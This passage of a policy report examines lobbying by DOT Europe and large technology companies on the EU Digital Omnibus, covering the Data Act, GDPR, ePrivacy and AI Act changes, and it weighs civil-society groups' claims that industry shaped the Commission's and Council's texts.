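The last demand concerns the Data Act, which gives users of connected products, from cars to kitchen appliances, access to the data these products generate. Users can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repairer. A manufacturer can refuse in exceptional cases if disclosing a trade secret would probably cause it serious economic damage. The Commission proposed letting manufacturers also refuse when the secrets might leak to countries that protect them less well.

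The signatories asked governments to ensure that trade secrets were "adequately protected", but did not propose any wording. This may have been a concession to other signatories, since most of DOT Europe's members offer online services and do not make connected products, although Apple, Google and Amazon do both. Giving manufacturers more grounds to refuse to share data makes it harder for independent repairers to compete with them, and the statement does not address this effect.

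Germany, France, Italy and others also wanted stronger protection, and the October text provides it. Germany nonetheless voted against the Council position, partly because it still considered the protection too weak. Austria and Estonia also voted against it.

### From the Council to Parliament

Governments took the extra time the signatories had requested. The Council had planned to agree on its position at the end of June, but eight member states led by Germany asked for a delay, according to the Czech association AAVIT. AAVIT considered this a success for a separate appeal by more than 30 associations. On 7 October ambassadors examined an Irish compromise without adopting it, and two weeks later they approved a revised version.

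Parliament is further behind. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The draft largely preserves safeguards covering people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the political camps were still far apart in early October.

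Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that. Until then, DOT Europe and its co-signatories can try to recover what they lost in the Council. For example, the Commission's proposal still includes the EU-level single-entry point, and Parliament could bring it back into the negotiations by supporting it.

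## How civil-society groups described industry lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, made the most detailed case that industry had shaped the Digital Omnibus. In January 2026 they argued that the Commission had adopted key demands of large technology companies. In October they made a similar charge against the member states. The January report discusses DOT Europe only briefly, quoting two of its requests. The Commission's proposal included one of them almost exactly as requested.

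### Lobbying papers beside legal texts

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) covers eight changes to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the AI Act. For each, the groups describe the likely effect, print the Commission's wording and quote what companies and associations had asked for. They took the quotations from responses to the Commission's call for evidence, papers in the German lobby register and letters to officials.

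In its summary, *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), The Good Lobby, another campaign group, counts seven of the eight changes as close to the positions of big technology companies. The exception is wider permission for automated decisions, such as those on loans. The two groups concluded that insurers had done most of the lobbying on that change, which makes the rest of their comparison more credible.

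One of the closer matches concerns pseudonymised data. DIGITALEUROPE wanted such data to fall outside the definition of personal data for any recipient that could not reasonably identify the people in it, and the Commission's new definition has much the same effect. But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly two months before the proposal, so the Commission may have taken the idea from the judgment.

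Google's request on the right of access matches the Commission's proposal less closely. This right lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In a paper of 16 August 2025, Google asked the German government to support an exception for requests that would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed an exception for requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

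Both Google's wording and the Commission's would weaken the position of a dismissed ride-hailing driver who asked the company for the records behind the decision in order to sue. Under Google's wording, the company could refuse if the records were too expensive to find. Under the Commission's, the expense would not matter, but the company could argue that the driver only wanted evidence for a lawsuit. According to the groups, the German government had also lobbied for a restriction, and it is at least as likely as Google to be the source of the Commission's wording.

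Google wanted the EU to delete the ePrivacy consent rule for cookies or, failing that, to exempt audience measurement, fraud prevention and frequency capping. The Commission exempted a website's own audience measurement, but not frequency capping.

### The two quotations from DOT Europe

The campaigners call DOT Europe a "Big Tech lobby organisation", a label that fits its largest members but not smaller ones such as Etsy and Mozilla. They give no figure for its spending and mention no meeting it attended.

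The stronger of the two quotations concerns the public database of high-risk AI systems. DOT Europe argued that a provider with "concrete justifications" that its system poses no significant risk should not have to register it. The Commission proposed to delete this duty, which is in Article 49(2) of the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE, a larger association, had asked for much more: an end to all mandatory registration and to the databases themselves. The Commission's text is therefore closer to DOT Europe's request than to DIGITALEUROPE's.

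The groups link the quotation to the Commission's feedback page for the package, so DOT Europe seems to have answered the call for evidence in autumn 2025 and asked for the exemption before the Commission proposed it. The joint statement of April 2026 defended a request that DOT Europe had already made alone.

This is good evidence that DOT Europe got what it wanted from the Commission, but weaker evidence that its lobbying was the reason. Officials trying to reduce paperwork could easily have decided on their own to drop a duty to register systems that their providers consider harmless. The campaigners also overstate the effect of the change when they write that it would remove "any possibility of public oversight", because authorities could still demand the provider's written reasoning.

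The other quotation comes from an undated letter to the government of Denmark, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025. Article 9 of the GDPR strictly limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. DOT Europe complained that these limits made AI development harder, particularly in healthcare, and wrote that AI models "need access to sensitive data" to be accurate, fair and culturally relevant.

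The Commission's clause on AI training doesn't really grant that access, because developers would still have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and, with some leeway, remove any they found. A company that wanted to train a diagnostic model on patients' ethnicity would gain little from the clause. Another proposal is closer to DOT Europe's point about fairness, because it would let providers of all AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. However, the groups quote Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American association, as evidence for that proposal.

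### Who replied to the allegations

The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' human rights records, collects the allegations and replies on a web page titled *EU*. According to the page, the Centre invited eight companies and associations, including DOT Europe, to respond to the January report. It also approached DOT Europe about a second report, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in February 2026. That report concerns the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law separate from the Digital Omnibus.

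Microsoft, which the Centre had asked only about the January report on the Omnibus, did not respond. The page's summary of the other replies concerns the February report. Nine companies and associations, including Apple, TikTok and DIGITALEUROPE, rejected that report's claims. CCIA declined to comment. DOT Europe, Google, Meta, Spotify, BusinessEurope and the Consumer Choice Center Europe did not respond. Of the nine that rejected the claims, the Centre had also asked only DIGITALEUROPE about the January report, so the replies do not amount to a general industry rebuttal of the January findings.

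The page shows no reply from DOT Europe to the January report either. The lack of a reply proves little, because an association with about five lobbyists may have decided that answering was not worth the time or the attention.

### Money and meetings

The lobbying figures civil-society groups cite mostly concern DOT Europe's members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at EUR 151 million, up from EUR 113 million in 2023. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than EUR 35 million in 2025. All five belong to DOT Europe, whose budget of roughly EUR 750,000 is about 0.5% of the industry total.

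Tech, energy and chemicals companies all spent record amounts on lobbying, according to AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Kitson's *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (2026), found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Commission and Parliament officials than any European company.

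According to the January report, Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term. Google attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members from France's Rassemblement National, a few days after the Commission published the package.

Part of Meta's increase may come from better records, since Parliament began requiring all its members to publish such meetings only in late 2023. The far right also won more seats in 2024. Neither seems enough to explain a rise from one meeting to 38. But the meetings that the groups tie most clearly to the Omnibus took place in December 2025, after the Commission had published its text, so they may affect how Parliament votes but could not have influenced the Commission's proposal.

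When Commission officials presented the package to the European Parliament, almost all political groups warned against weakening protections in favour of "Big Tech", according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*.

### The wider protest

The two groups joined an already large protest. In November 2025, 127 organisations criticised the package in an open letter, and EDRi called it a major rollback of the EU's digital protections. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that it would mainly benefit large companies at consumers' expense. These objections concerned what the proposals contained and who would gain from them, and their validity does not depend on whether the industry lobbied the Commission.

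EDRi later objected, in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (2026), that the EU had reopened the AI Act before many of its safeguards had started to apply. It feared that powerful companies would learn to wait until a law takes effect, call it "too difficult" and ask for a shortcut. This worry is reasonable whatever the origin of the Omnibus, because the delay rewarded only the companies that had put off preparing.

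In February 2026, campaigners also objected to Aura Salla serving as a rapporteur, one of the members who draft Parliament's position, because she had been a lobbyist for Meta. Meta is a member of DOT Europe, but the complaint was not about the association.

### The charge against Germany and Ireland

The campaigners had turned to national governments by the time the member states agreed on their position on the data omnibus on 21 October 2026. A week later, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) presented the two groups' new research. It begins with an unpublished email from March 2026 from Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, to a Danish official. Ruby had heard that the Council under Cyprus's presidency was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals and asked whether there was time to discuss it.

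Duffy attributes the Council's reversal on the proposals to a massive lobbying campaign. Cyprus and other governments had tried to undo the worst of them. Seven months after the email, under Ireland's presidency and with German support, the Council restored many of them and in some cases weakened protections further.

The email shows that Meta was worried and knew whom to ask, but it does not by itself show how the official replied or whether Denmark changed its position as a result.

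The evidence from Germany mainly concerns access to government. *OpenAI-Chef Altman trifft Regierung* (Schöneberg, 2026) reports that technology companies met the federal government more than 100 times, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw the chancellor or ministers five times in a year. In September 2025, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised Altman's "incredible vision" at an award ceremony and promised to give AI "the training data it needs". OpenAI was not among the members that DOT Europe named in 2024, so Altman's meetings are not evidence about the association.

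Germany also does not seem to have acted simply on behalf of American companies. According to EDRi, Germany and Poland led the blocking minority that stopped the Cypriot text in June. Germany's vote against the Irish text in October, partly over trade secrets, suggests that German manufacturers had at least as much influence on the government as Meta or OpenAI.

Ireland's ties to the technology companies are closer. Two companies, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40 per cent of its corporate tax in 2024, or about EUR 11 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). In July, more than 50 academics called on Ireland to step aside from digital and tax laws during its presidency. The Irish Times' *Details of Taoiseach's correspondence with tech giant Apple withheld on security grounds* (2026) reported that large technology companies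 lobbied the government on AI and online safety before the presidency began, and that Apple's Tim Cook wrote to the prime minister.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told The Brussels Times that Ireland could not be trusted as an "honest broker". The presidency's spokesperson declined to comment on that but said the package would fully uphold privacy and fundamental rights. Barry Colfer, research director at a Dublin institute for European affairs, thought that Ireland took the role seriously and that its position reflected a wider division in the EU. Colfer has a point, since Germany and other large member states informally supported the clause on AI training. Ireland also depends so heavily on two companies for its corporate tax that its government has a reason to protect their interests even without being lobbied.

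DOT Europe lobbied governments through the joint statement of May 2026, with mixed results. Industry was still dissatisfied in September, when the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) told member states that cookies, incident reporting and trade secrets needed "further work".

### Did lobbying cause the changes?

Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told members of Parliament on 26 January 2026 that simplification "has nothing to do with US lobbying". In *€500 billion-worth European data economy troubles continue*, an opinion piece that supports the reform, Markeviciute (2026) quotes Nikolay's argument that the agenda predated the current US administration and came from European companies' complaints and the reports by Enrico Letta on the single market and Mario Draghi on competitiveness. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, has also denied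 that the package yields to outside pressure.

Nikolay's dates are good evidence against the claim that Washington started the campaign, but weaker evidence against the January report. American companies lobbied in Brussels long before Donald Trump returned to office, and the companies could still influence the details of a reform that Europeans had begun.

National governments had also asked for simpler rules before the Commission made its proposal. The joint statement of May 2026, available from the Business Software Alliance, cites the Budapest Declaration of 2024 and the European Council's conclusions of March 2025. Late technical standards were a further reason to change the AI Act. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted at least 12 months between the standards and the high-risk duties, but the Commission offered only six for Annex III systems.

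European companies made many of the same requests as American ones. EAIF (2026), speaking for European AI start-ups, complained of "overbroad interpretations of personal data" and unclear legal bases for developing AI. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a June appeal on behalf of European technology companies, urged governments to let companies train AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

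DOT Europe and the European companies both wanted to remove the article on a browser signal for cookie choices, but the European companies did so partly because they feared DOT Europe's own members. The June appeal warned against giving "new leverage to a handful of gatekeeper browsers". Google and Apple, which make the two most widely used browsers, are both members of DOT Europe.

These explanations account better for why the Omnibus exists than for how it is worded. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technology strategist Berjon calls the instinct behind the Draghi and Letta reports sound, but finds that only a few of the Commission's data provisions simplify anything, while a larger number would work against its stated aims. If that is right, a general wish for simpler rules cannot explain why the Commission chose those provisions, and lobbying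 becomes a more plausible part of the explanation.

To prove that lobbying influenced the text, one would need a draft that changed after a company or association submitted its wording. DOT Europe's own account of the amendment to another law that it gave the Belgian presidency in 2024 is closer to that kind of evidence than either quotation in the January report.
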